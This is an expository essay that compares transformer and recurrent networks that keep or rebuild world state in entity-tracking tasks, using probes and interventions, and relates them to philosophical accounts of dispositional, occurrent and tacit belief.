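# Dispositional and occurrent representation in networks that recompute world state on demand

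## Networks that keep world state and networks that rebuild it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Many texts describe situations that change as the text goes on: recipes, computer programs, records of chess games, stories in which people carry things around. To predict the next word of such a text, a model often needs to know the world state, the facts about the situation at a given moment, such as which object is in which box. Researchers call computing those facts state tracking.

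A network can track the state of the world by keeping a description of the whole situation and revising it whenever a new sentence arrives, or by storing a record of each change and working out the situation only when a prediction depends on it. The two methods can produce identical output. Whether a network that uses the second method has a model of the world in the same sense as one that uses the first is partly an empirical question about neural networks and partly a philosophical question about what it takes to represent something.

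### How a transformer processes text

Current large language models use the transformer, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers changes these vectors step by step, and the network uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which "Louisiana" should receive a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write longer text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again.

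Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feedforward block then processes the vector at each token separately. Inside the attention block, several units called attention heads run in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

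$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix that stays the same for every text, and the number $a_{i,j}$ fixes how much position $j$ contributes. The condition $j \le i$ matters a good deal for state tracking. Information flows only forwards, so nothing that the network computes at an early sentence can depend on a question that comes later.

The network adds each block's output to the vector at a position instead of replacing the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result to it, and that result stays there unless a later layer deletes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this description as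 a formal proposition, in which the residual stream is the only route between components at different layers and positions.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text, including the vectors in the residual stream. The general rule that moving an object takes it out of its old box has to come from the weights, but the location of an apple in a new story has to come from the activations, because training ended before the network processed the story.

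### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network handles a text with a single hidden state, a vector of fixed size that it revises at every token:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new token, $h_{t-1}$ the previous hidden state, and $g$ the same function at every step. Whatever the network retains from a long text has to fit into $h$. A transformer doesn't have this bottleneck, because it keeps vectors for every earlier token and later tokens can draw on all of them through attention. But Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that a recurrent network takes as many steps as the text has tokens, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far smaller than the number of tokens. A transformer therefore cannot use a separate layer for each change in a long story.

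The contrast shows up in trained networks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes a modified state-space model, a type of recurrent design that runs efficiently in parallel. With one layer, it learns to work out the order of objects after a series of reshuffles, as an ordinary recurrent network does. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) used long lists of changes to variables, like those in a computer program. Its networks, each with 275 million weights, trained on lists of 8 to 256 changes and were tested on lists of up to 64,000. When the changes gave a variable a new value or added to its old one, Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, stayed accurate at every length. The transformers lost accuracy on long lists, some as soon as the lists outgrew the training lengths and others at around ten times those lengths. When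 variables swapped values, every design failed well before 64,000 changes. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, fell to chance on the swapping and adding tasks once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Recurrent networks can more easily keep world state and transformers can more easily rebuild it, but either can use the other method. A recurrent network could fill its hidden state with a list of recent changes, and a transformer could compute the position of every object at each full stop. Which method a trained network uses can be established only by examining it.

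### A story about boxes

A small example helps to keep the methods apart. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, devised a test in which objects go into boxes, come out of them and move between them. This is a shortened version:

> The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the ...

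The correct continuation names the peach, the watch and the apple. The original has seven boxes, at most three objects in each, and a stock of 100 nouns. Each story has twelve operations, with a question about each box at the start and after each operation, for a total of 91 questions per story.

In 2021 Li and colleagues reported that the contents of beakers in a chemistry-like game could be recovered from a language model's activations with about 75% accuracy. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the result and found that 62.7% of the beakers had never changed. Many others had just undergone an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which reveals that the beaker is empty. On the 12.4% of cases that required following the changes, accuracy was 3.1%. Their box test therefore has no operation that empties a box, and its nouns give no hint of where an object will end up.

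*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) argues that tracking objects through numbered boxes is quite unlike the updating that readers do as they follow a story, and it reports that language models perform much better on natural narratives. That is a fair criticism of the box test as a measure of ability, but the test has an advantage as an illustration because it has few rules and nobody can dispute the answers.

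### Three imaginary networks

Suppose three networks all complete the story correctly. The keeping network rewrites a full list of what each box contains after every sentence. The rebuilding network records one change at each sentence and combines these records when the question arrives. The table network stores an answer for every possible text and looks up the one that matches.

A little notation makes the difference between keeping and rebuilding exact. Let $s_0$ be the arrangement that the opening sentence describes. Each later sentence expresses an update $u$, a function that takes one arrangement and returns the next, so that $s_1 = u_1(s_0)$ and $s_2 = u_2(s_1)$. After $T$ updates the world state is

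$$s_T = u_T(u_{T-1}(\dots u_1(s_0)\dots))$$

and the answer to a question $q$ is $q(s_T)$, the part of the arrangement that the question concerns. The keeping network stores $s_t$ at each step. The rebuilding network stores $s_0$ and the separate updates, and computes the answer from them at the end.

| Sentence | Keeping network stores | Rebuilding network stores |
|---|---|---|
| Opening description | $s_0$: apple in 0; peach in 1; jar in 2 | $s_0$: apple in 0; peach in 1; jar in 2 |
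| Put the watch into Box 1 | $s_1$: apple in 0; peach, watch in 1; jar in 2 | $u_1$: watch into 1 |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | $s_2$: apple in 0; peach, watch in 1; 2 empty | $u_2$: jar out of 2 |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | $s_3$: 0 empty; peach, watch, apple in 1; 2 empty | $u_3$: apple from 0 to 1 |

The rebuilding network never has to compute all of $s_3$. For a question about Box 1, it can take the peach from the opening description, add the watch from $u_1$ and the apple from $u_3$, and ignore the jar. This is a pure case of on-demand state, because the network computes only the contents of Box 1, and only after the question names that box. Whether it can skip records this way depends on how the operations are worded. If the last operation were "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", the network would first have to work out what Box 0 held. A long story full of such sentences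 would force it to go through most of the records for any question, which is also why swaps between variables are much harder to track than plain assignments.

A network that rebuilds state also does not have to process the updates in order. Because updates are functions, it can merge neighbouring ones before it applies them to anything. For example, $u_2$ and $u_3$ together amount to "jar out of 2, apple from 0 to 1". Merging in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, takes three rounds for eight updates and ten rounds for a thousand. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states this way, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, observe that in such a scheme the activations encode maps from initial to final states instead of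 the states themselves. Such a network does a lot of computation before the question arrives but still has no up-to-date table of boxes.

The table network memorises the result for every input sequence. Liu and colleagues note that a shallow network could do this in principle, but would have to be exceptionally wide. Suppose there are three boxes and four objects, and removed objects can return. An object in a box can come out or go to either of the other boxes, and an object outside can go into any of the three, so there are three possible operations per object and twelve in all. A sequence of twelve operations can therefore unfold in $12^{12}$ ways, about 8.9 trillion, from one starting arrangement. The boxes have only 256 possible arrangements, since each of the four objects has four places to be. The keeping network has to tell only these 256 apart however long the story gets, and the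 rebuilding network has to store one short record per sentence. Nobody will build the table network, but it is a useful comparison because its answers are as good as those of the other two, and most people would still hesitate to credit it with any understanding of boxes.

### Looking inside: probes and interventions

The three networks agree on every answer, so a question-and-answer test cannot distinguish them. Researchers who want to know how a network arrives at its output examine its activations instead, mostly with two tools.

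A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train to read a property from the network's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. For the box test, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained a global probe for each object, which had to name the box the object was in or report that it was in none, and a local probe, which had only to report whether the object was in the box under question. On the keeping network, global probes should succeed at the end of every sentence. On the rebuilding network they should succeed at the opening description, which it stores whole, and fail from the first update onwards, while local probes should succeed at the last token, after the question has named a box. (The real language models that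 Tang and colleagues examined look more like the rebuilding network.)

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they change activations during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. A common intervention is to copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which copying the output of one feedforward block switches the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

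To distinguish the keeping network from the rebuilding one, an experimenter could run each on the box story and on a second version whose first operation is "Put the book into Box 1". The experimenter would then rerun each network on the original story, replacing its activations at the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2" with those from the second version. That sentence is the same in both stories. In the keeping network, the substituted activations hold the whole table, including the book, so the answer becomes peach, book and apple. In the rebuilding network, they hold only a record about the jar, so the answer is still peach, watch and apple.

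The difference between the networks is real and detectable, even though no question about the boxes reveals it. Philosophers make a related distinction between beliefs that are active in a person's mind at the moment and beliefs the person holds without currently thinking about them. People who build tools for reading models have more immediate concerns. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. They want to check the justification against what the model represents internally, partly to detect deception. An inspector could read the table in the keeping network at any time, but one who looked at the rebuilding network before the question came would find the opening arrangement and the records of later changes, with no up-to-date table. Which of these networks has a world model, and does anything practical depend on the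 answer?

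## Occurrent belief, dispositional belief and the mere disposition to believe

A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France, even though she is not thinking about Paris and nothing she is doing expresses the belief. It would be odd to say that she loses it every night and regains it every morning. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, or standing, because she holds it while it is inactive and it can become active when it is relevant. If someone wakes her with a quiz question and she thinks "Paris", the belief becomes occurrent, meaning that it is active at that time. Most beliefs are dispositional most of the time, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, people can keep only a few in mind at once.

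Just before the question arrives, the rebuilding network in the box story looks rather like the sleeper. It will name the contents of Box 1 as soon as the question mentions that box, but it doesn't yet contain a list of them. Whether it already has a dispositional belief that Box 1 holds the peach, the watch and the apple depends on what a dispositional belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

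### Where the distinction comes from

A disposition is a property a thing has because of what it would do in certain conditions. Salt, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) applied this idea to the mind and argued against treating every mental word as the name of an inner event. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) quotes Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. That person readily tells others so and agrees when they say it. Ryle called such a disposition multi-track because it shows itself in many kinds of behaviour.

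H. H. Price set out the alternatives more fully around 1960, in a lecture that the Gifford Archives publish as *The Dispositional Analysis*. On the older view, which he calls the occurrence analysis, believing is something that happens in the mind. For Locke and Newman it was an act of assent, and for Hume it was the force with which an idea comes to mind. On the dispositional analysis, a belief is more like a taste for oysters. People can acquire or lose such a taste, but having it is not an event.

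Price had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC without constantly having the date in mind. He argues that anyone who defends the occurrence analysis must allow for such beliefs or accept that we lose most of our beliefs whenever we fall asleep. Both sides therefore agree that "believe" has a dispositional use, but they disagree about whether it has any other. "Fear" has two uses, since someone who fears adders has a standing fear even where there are no adders, and feels actual fear on meeting one. According to the dispositional analysis, "believe" has only the dispositional use. On this view, when Price thinks about the founding of Rome, he entertains the proposition, which is an event, and he has the belief, but no further event of believing takes place.

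He also warns against assuming that dispositions last. Sealing wax is sticky only while it is in the candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards, and a driver may believe for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead before recognising a mirage. David Armstrong's *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) put more weight on what underlies the disposition. It treated a belief as a real state of the believer, a kind of map that the person steers by, which exists even when it has no effects.

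Philosophers today mostly ignore Price's scruple and talk freely of occurrent beliefs, but they disagree about what makes a state occurrent. Bartlett's *Occurrent states* (2018) rejects two common assumptions, that occurrent states are the conscious ones and that they are the manifestations of dispositions, and proposes that they are active states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes an "online" attitude as one that is influencing behaviour or other mental states, and adds that other people sometimes notice such attitudes before the person who has them does. Someone may act on envy all afternoon without realising it, for example, which is a problem for the assumption that occurrent states are conscious.

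The word "occurrent" also suggests an event, which is a problem because events and states differ. A sneeze happens and takes time, whereas being tall is a state, which simply holds. Steward's *Occurrent States* (2018) replies to Matthew Soteriou's argument that some mental states must be occurrent by nature. She thinks he underestimates how hard it is to explain how anything occurrent could be a state at all. Bartlett's reading is the most useful for comparing people with networks, as David Chalmers has since done, because it lets us ask whether a state is active without first deciding whether it is conscious. "Active" is still ambiguous. It could mean that something is changing inside the state or that the state is affecting something else.

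### Audi's argument

Suppose Ruth once learned from a quiz book that Lisbon lies west of Berlin. Tom has never considered the matter, but he knows the map of Europe well and would agree if asked. Both would give the same answer about equally quickly. *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (Robert Audi, *Noûs*, 1994) distinguishes these cases. On Audi's account, Ruth already has a dispositional belief, while Tom has only a disposition to believe, meaning that he is ready to form a belief he does not yet have.

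The argument depends on what happens when Ruth and Tom are asked the question. Ruth retrieves from memory a belief she has had since she read the quiz book. Tom has to form the belief, so he ends up with one more than he had before. Being disposed to acquire something doesn't mean already having it, just as someone who catches colds easily may not have one today.

Audi compares the three states to ways a computer can make information available. An occurrent belief is like text on the screen. A dispositional belief is like text in the computer's memory, which the user can bring up by scrolling. A disposition to believe is like a result that the computer could calculate from what is in memory but has not yet calculated.

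His most persuasive example is someone who gets carried away in conversation and talks too loudly. If she thought about it for a moment, she would immediately believe that she was talking too loudly and lower her voice. But she doesn't lower it, which would be hard to explain if she already had the belief, because she has no wish to disturb anyone. So a person can be disposed to believe something without believing it.

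Anyone who understands counting would agree, of any whole number, that the next one is larger. If each such disposition to agree were already a belief, everyone who can count would have infinitely many beliefs about numbers. Audi can say instead that they have a limited number of beliefs and are ready to form any number of others. He can also explain why Tom would naturally protest that he believed it all along. The answer came to him without effort or any feeling of discovery, so it felt like remembering.

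Price similarly held in his lecture that a person believes a proposition only if he has entertained it at least sometimes. His reason was that for centuries people acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but they could not have believed it before anyone had the concept of a vitamin. By Price's test, Tom does not believe that Lisbon lies west of Berlin either.

Audi's example of the loud talker proves that a disposition to believe can exist without the belief, but it does not prove that this is Tom's situation. The loud talker behaves differently from someone who believes that she is talking too loudly, and this difference is the evidence that she lacks the belief. Tom's behaviour provides no such evidence, because if he set out from Berlin for Lisbon he would head west without hesitating, exactly as Ruth would.

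The argument from numbers also assumes that each belief takes up room in the head. Someone who thinks that beliefs are only dispositions can accept infinitely many of them. Even a rubber band has infinitely many dispositions, one for each length to which it could stretch.

The boundary between retrieving and forming a belief is also less clear than the computer comparison suggests. If someone asks Ruth what she ate last Tuesday, she may remember only that she was at her sister's and that her sister always cooks fish on Tuesdays, and infer that she ate fish. This feels like remembering, but part of it is inference. Tom's mental map might already contain the relative positions of Lisbon and Berlin, though he has never put them into words. Philosophers who write about tacit belief discuss how far a mind believes what it can easily derive. Audi's position, though, needs an account of what it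 is for a belief to be in memory.

### The belief as a stored item

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief illustrates the representational theory with the example of Kai, who reads that some astronomers no longer classify Pluto as a planet. On this theory, he stores a representation of that fact and recalls it when necessary, and the belief, in one way of speaking, is the stored item itself. Jerry Fodor developed the idea into a theory on which thinking uses an inner language, and having a belief means having a sentence of that language in the right role. Philosophers often say that the sentence is in the person's "belief box".

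Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a version of the theory in *Against dispositionalism* (2017). They hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations that are literally stored, in the same sense that computers store representations. A structured representation has parts that other thoughts can reuse. The thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a part, which explains why both are about tigers.

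They dislike the picture of a box, because it suggests that the mind keeps all its beliefs in one place. They prefer to think of storage as fragmented. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that it was parallel to a certain railway, and that the railway ran east to west. These beliefs cannot all be true, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain how he could hold them together by supposing that his mind stored them in separate places and used them at different times. (Whether the store has to be inside the head is another dispute, whose most famous example is Otto, a man who relies on a notebook in place of memory.)

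### The belief as a profile of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a different answer for two decades. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, starts from the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that people associate with a thing. A typical tiger has stripes and four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of a belief consists of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised to find none there, and conclude that there is beer in the house. On this account, having the belief is just matching this profile well enough.

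The profile includes feelings and inferences as well as outward behaviour, which makes the theory richer than early twentieth-century behaviourism. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Joe can believe that there is beer in his fridge and never offer it to anyone because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel calls such an exception excused, meaning that its explanation gives us no reason to expect Joe to depart from the rest of the profile. If Joe understood the question and sincerely denied that he had any beer, we would conclude that he did not realise it was there.

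Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, calls this a superficial account, which he does not mean as a criticism. Deep accounts instead identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. To argue for the superficial account, he imagines a woman, Andi, whose brain contains an inner sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall, but who has none of the dispositions that go with it. She would guess that a newborn giraffe is no more than three feet tall, and would be surprised to hear otherwise. He thinks it would be strange to insist that the sentence makes her believe it. He also describes visitors from another planet who trade, plan and feel as if they valued molybdenum above gold. People would naturally say that they do value it more, without knowing anything about their biology or how their minds work.

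In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the stereotype account of belief, which they regard as the old dispositional theory with small changes. On that account, how a network produces the pattern of dispositions makes no difference to whether it has the belief.

### Fading memories and numbers of planets

Schwitzgebel argues that the stored-item theory makes belief too all-or-nothing. Suppose that over many years a person gradually loses the ability to recall someone's name, and then even to recognise it. There seems to be no moment at which the belief disappears. The profile theory predicts this, because the person matches the profile a little less well each year, whereas a stored item seems to be either present or absent.

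Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the example confuses storage with access. The mind may still store the name when the person can no longer recall it, which is why she can sometimes recognise it. Access comes in degrees, since more or fewer mental systems may be able to use an item, with more or less difficulty. The description of the case doesn't settle whether this person has lost the item or only the means of reaching it, so that would have to be tested. This seems a good defence against the charge that the theory cannot handle gradual forgetting, but it isn't independent evidence that an item survives in any particular case.

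Schwitzgebel's other challenge is to say which beliefs the mind contains. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine. What about fewer than ten, or fewer than 127? The list has no end, and he doubts that there is a definite answer about which of these the mind contains. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that there is, and that experiments could find it. On their view, the person stores some of these propositions and infers others when they come up. Inference takes time, so, other things being equal, a person should agree more quickly that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. Reaction times are therefore evidence about storage, but they caution that the slower answer is not always the inferred one. Retrieving an old password, for example, can take longer than working out whether the universe contains more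 atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

Schwitzgebel has since made the challenge harder. When Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer, she believes that there is beer in the fridge, that it is in the door, that there are at least three bottles, that it is probably a cheap brand, and so on. If the possible descriptions vary in nine independent ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. Schwitzgebel thinks the question of which one her mind retrieved before she stood up is a pseudo-problem that arises only because the theory requires an exact answer. A defender could say that Cynthia stores one detailed map of the fridge instead of a billion sentences. But then many of her beliefs would be derivable from the map rather than stored, and people do not believe everything that follows from what they store. Someone ignorant of geometry may have a triangle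 on a mental map without believing that its angles add up to 180 degrees.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's best reply is that a disposition does not produce behaviour without an event, such as the activation of a representation, just as a fragile glass does not break unless something hits it. If the dispositionalist answers that an underlying structure causes the behaviour, then the theory should include that structure.

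Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue against dispositionalism using a card-sorting experiment by Jerome Bruner and colleagues. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer errors than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the form in which people represent the task. A dispositionalist can include the slowness in a belief's dispositional profile, but that doesn't explain why it occurs.

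Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverted behaviour must have inner causes, but being extraverted is just fitting the pattern, whatever those causes are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that traits help us predict what people will do, but deny that a trait is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. They want a theory of belief to describe that mechanism.

Perhaps only a mind with the right stored items ever acquires the full profile, so that the two theories disagree only in far-fetched cases. Schwitzgebel considers this compromise in *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), a post on his blog, and calls it too concessive, partly because he expects real minds to be messier than a store of neat propositions. The compromise doesn't apply to the imaginary box networks, because they have the same pattern of answers but different contents, and the theories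 disagree about such cases.

### The rebuilding network just before the question

Audi, Schwitzgebel, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum developed these views for people, so applying them to a network extends their work. After the rebuilding network has processed the last sentence of the story, but before any question arrives, it holds only the opening arrangement and three update records. Does it believe at that point that Box 1 contains the peach, the watch and the apple?

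On Audi's account, the rebuilding network has a disposition to believe the answer but does not yet believe it. His computer comparison fits almost exactly, since the network can calculate the answer from its memory but has not done so. The keeping network has the answer in its table and only has to look it up, so its belief is dispositional. The rebuilding network has no stored belief about the present location even of the peach, which never moves. The opening description puts the peach in Box 1, but it also puts the jar in Box 2, which is out of date, and the network cannot rely on either entry until it has checked the later records.

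But the way Audi's distinction applies to a network depends on the question. If the question is where the apple is, the last record about the apple already gives Box 1, and finding it is much like remembering where you last put your keys. If the question is what Box 1 contains, the network has to combine three records. Had the last sentence moved the contents of Box 0 without naming them, the network would have had to work out where the apple is too. A single network could therefore have dispositional beliefs about some facts in a story and mere dispositions to believe others.

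Schwitzgebel's theory may well allow that the rebuilding network has the belief, because it answers and draws further conclusions as a believer would, and does so as well as the keeping network. Its disposition to do this lasts only while it is processing this story, but dispositions can be brief. Price's sealing wax is sticky for an even shorter time. A more serious problem is that a network that only completes sentences about boxes matches very little of the profile. It never looks in a box, and presumably it feels no surprise when one turns out to be empty. But the keeping network falls short in the same way, so this gives no reason to credit only one of them with the belief.

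The theory would distinguish the networks only if their dispositions differed, for instance if the rebuilding network made mistakes sooner in long stories or gave inconsistent answers about different boxes. The table network, which memorised its answers, also fits the pattern. Anyone who denies that it has beliefs about boxes therefore has a reason to doubt that the pattern of answers is enough for belief.

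For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, what the network believes depends on what it stores. If its activations count as structured representations, which would need a separate argument, the rebuilding network might believe that the apple moved from Box 0 to Box 1. It would not yet believe that Box 1 contains three things, because it has to infer that from the records. Their reaction-time test does not carry over directly, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so takes as long to give an easy answer as a hard one. A researcher could look instead for the layer at which the answer first appears, or use an intervention like the one with the book. Nobody can do either with Cynthia, which is part of why it seems pointless to ask which of a billion descriptions she retrieved, but an experimenter has some chance of finding out what a network retrieved.

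## Explicit, implicit and tacit information

Whether a belief is active is a separate question from how a mind or machine holds the information behind it. Ruth's belief that Lisbon lies west of Berlin is usually inactive, though on the stored-item theory her mind contains a distinct item for it. Fluent English speakers, by contrast, rely on rules of grammar in every conversation, though most cannot state them. Roughly, philosophers call information explicit when a system can use it without further derivation. They call information that a system has less directly "implicit" or "tacit", though not always consistently.

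Explicit representation is also distinct from consciousness. Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness* that the visual system processes a great deal of information that nobody can report. He thinks the brain probably represents much of it explicitly, even though the person doesn't explicitly know it. The accounts below concern what a system contains and in what form, so they can apply to a neural network whether or not it is conscious.

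### The queen that came out early

Daniel Dennett's *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, recounts a chess program designer's complaint about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett adds that the rival program contained no statement that the queen should come out early. The tendency emerged from parts of the program that did other jobs.

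The story is a problem for Fodor's theory that having a belief means having an inner sentence in the right role. On this theory the designer's remark was false, although it predicted the program's play well.

How much Dennett's story about the chess program proves depends on how the program worked. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, distinguishes the text of a program from what the machine represents while running it. Suppose a rule makes the machine adopt the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which usually arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen. The program then contains no rule about bringing out the queen early, but the running machine constructs the goal of deploying the queen in game after game. Cummins sets this case aside as boring and assumes that Dennett had in mind a machine that never constructs the goal.

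His distinction matters for neural networks too. Even if a search of a network's weights finds no list of what each box contains, the network could still write one into its activations each time it processes a story.

### Dennett's three styles

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett distinguished three ways of having information. A system has information explicitly if it contains a physical structure that encodes the information, located where it can affect what the system does, and a mechanism for reading the code. It has information implicitly if the information follows logically from something explicit. It has information tacitly if the way it works embodies the information without encoding it anywhere.

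Dennett's example of the tacit style is a pocket calculator, which gives correct answers to a huge number of sums. Its circuits display a 4 when someone presses the keys for 2 + 2, but they contain neither a list of the truths of arithmetic nor axioms from which to derive them. Dennett argued that any system with explicit information also needs some tacit know-how, because a machine that needed a written instruction for reading each written instruction could never begin. Fodor accepts this point, and Steiner notes that Fodor's theory leaves the most basic rules to hardwired processes for the same reason.

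Just before the question in the box story, the contents of Box 1 are explicit in the keeping network if its later layers read the table. In the rebuilding network, the opening arrangement and the three updates are explicit, but the present contents of Box 1 are only implicit. The rule that a moved object leaves its old box is tacit in both networks.

Dennett's sense of "implicit" is broad enough to include every theorem that Euclid's axioms imply, even those nobody will ever prove. Similarly, the four sentences of the box story imply the contents of Box 1, and so do the records inside a faulty network that stores every change correctly but cannot combine them. Logical implication therefore doesn't distinguish this network from the rebuilding network. To understand what a network can do, we also need to know which of the implied facts it can derive.

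Dennett counts information as explicit only if the system itself contains something that can read it. If a probe recovers the location of the peach from activations that the rest of the network ignores, the researcher has learned where the peach is, but by Dennett's standard the network does not have that information explicitly.

### A stored core and its easy consequences

Someone who thinks that minds store beliefs, but who doesn't want to fill them with endless facts about the number of planets, might say that we believe what we store together with whatever follows from it easily. Hartry Field's *Mental Representation* (1978) and William Lycan's *Tacit Belief* (1986) both discuss proposals of this kind. To state the idea as a definition, let $C$ be the finite set of propositions that a person $S$ stores as beliefs, often called the core. Then

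$$S \text{ believes } p \iff p \in C \ \text{ or } \ p \text{ follows easily, for } S, \text{ from } C$$

Beliefs outside the core are tacit beliefs. (This sense of "tacit" is closer to what Dennett called implicit than to his calculator.)

This definition is meant to imply that people believe many things they have never considered. Few people have ever wondered whether an elephant would fit in a teapot, but it seems natural to say they already believed it would not. Audi would reply that they had only a disposition to believe this.

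The word "easily" is harder to defend. Without it, anyone who stores Euclid's axioms would believe every theorem of his geometry. The same happens if we keep the word but also count whatever follows easily from a tacit belief, because a long proof is a chain of easy steps. The definition therefore has to limit the number of steps from the core, and it is hard to see why four steps should be allowed but not five.

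Ease also varies with the person and the occasion. Someone who enjoys mental arithmetic may see at once that 391 is not prime, while most people would need paper. She may need paper too when she is tired, but it would be strange to say that a bad night's sleep had made her lose thousands of beliefs. A defender can answer that belief, like baldness, has vague boundaries. That seems fair, but it gives up some of the precision that made stored items attractive, and Schwitzgebel could give the same answer without positing a store.

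The word "follows" also causes trouble, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone stores both "Nassau Street runs north to south" and "Nassau Street does not run north to south". The first implies "Nassau Street runs north to south or the moon is made of cheese", which together with the second implies that the moon is made of cheese. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway contradicted each other, so the same conclusion follows from them in only a step or two more, yet he plainly did not believe it.

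So "follows" has to mean something like "is what this person would infer", mistakes included. On this reading, a gambler who remembers five heads in a row and would readily conclude that tails is due already tacitly believes it, which sounds right. But the definition now depends on what people are ready to conclude, and Audi's point was that being ready to form a belief is not enough to have it.

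For the rebuilding network, $C$ consists of the opening arrangement and the three update records. The contents of Box 1 follow from these in a few steps that the network can carry out, so on this definition it has a tacit belief about them before it is asked. With a thousand updates the answer still follows, but perhaps not easily. On this view, the transformers that lost accuracy on long lists of changes to variables would have had fewer tacit beliefs about those variables as the lists grew.

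### Cummins on information that nothing represents

Core-and-consequences accounts start with stored representations and add what follows from them. Cummins describes information that a system has without storing it in any representation, and gives three ways a chess program could come to favour early queen moves.

A program's flow of control can carry information. For example, a program that finds faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. While it checks them, its being at that stage carries the information that the power supply works, even if its memory doesn't record this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and move on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. Its designer meant this to hold the queen back. But the scoring routine gives aggressive moves higher scores, which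 suits the middle of the game, and few opening moves are aggressive. The program therefore rejects the other pieces' moves and turns to the queen much too soon, though it has no goal of moving her early.

The surroundings in which a program runs can also carry part of the information. Cummins imagines directions to his house that mention only left and right turns, intersections and a count of houses. Someone with these directions and a similar set for Paul's house would have to follow both, on the ground or on a detailed map, to find out whether Cummins and Paul live in the same place. The directions carry that information only in combination with the geography. Similarly, a chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit by drawing out its queen. Cummins remarks that bringing out the queen is then really the opponent's goal.

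A network can depend on its texts in a similar way. Suppose a network always places an object in the box where the latest sentence naming that object puts it. This works in the box story, where every sentence names the object it affects. If the last sentence were "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", the network would leave the apple in Box 0. The regularity that made its answers correct was in the stories, much as the location of the house was in the streets.

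Information can also lie in the instructions that a system executes. A repair expert may follow the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". A novice may instead believe that an appliance won't start unless it is plugged in, and infer what to check. Cummins denies that these are two forms of the same knowledge, because the expert knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out.

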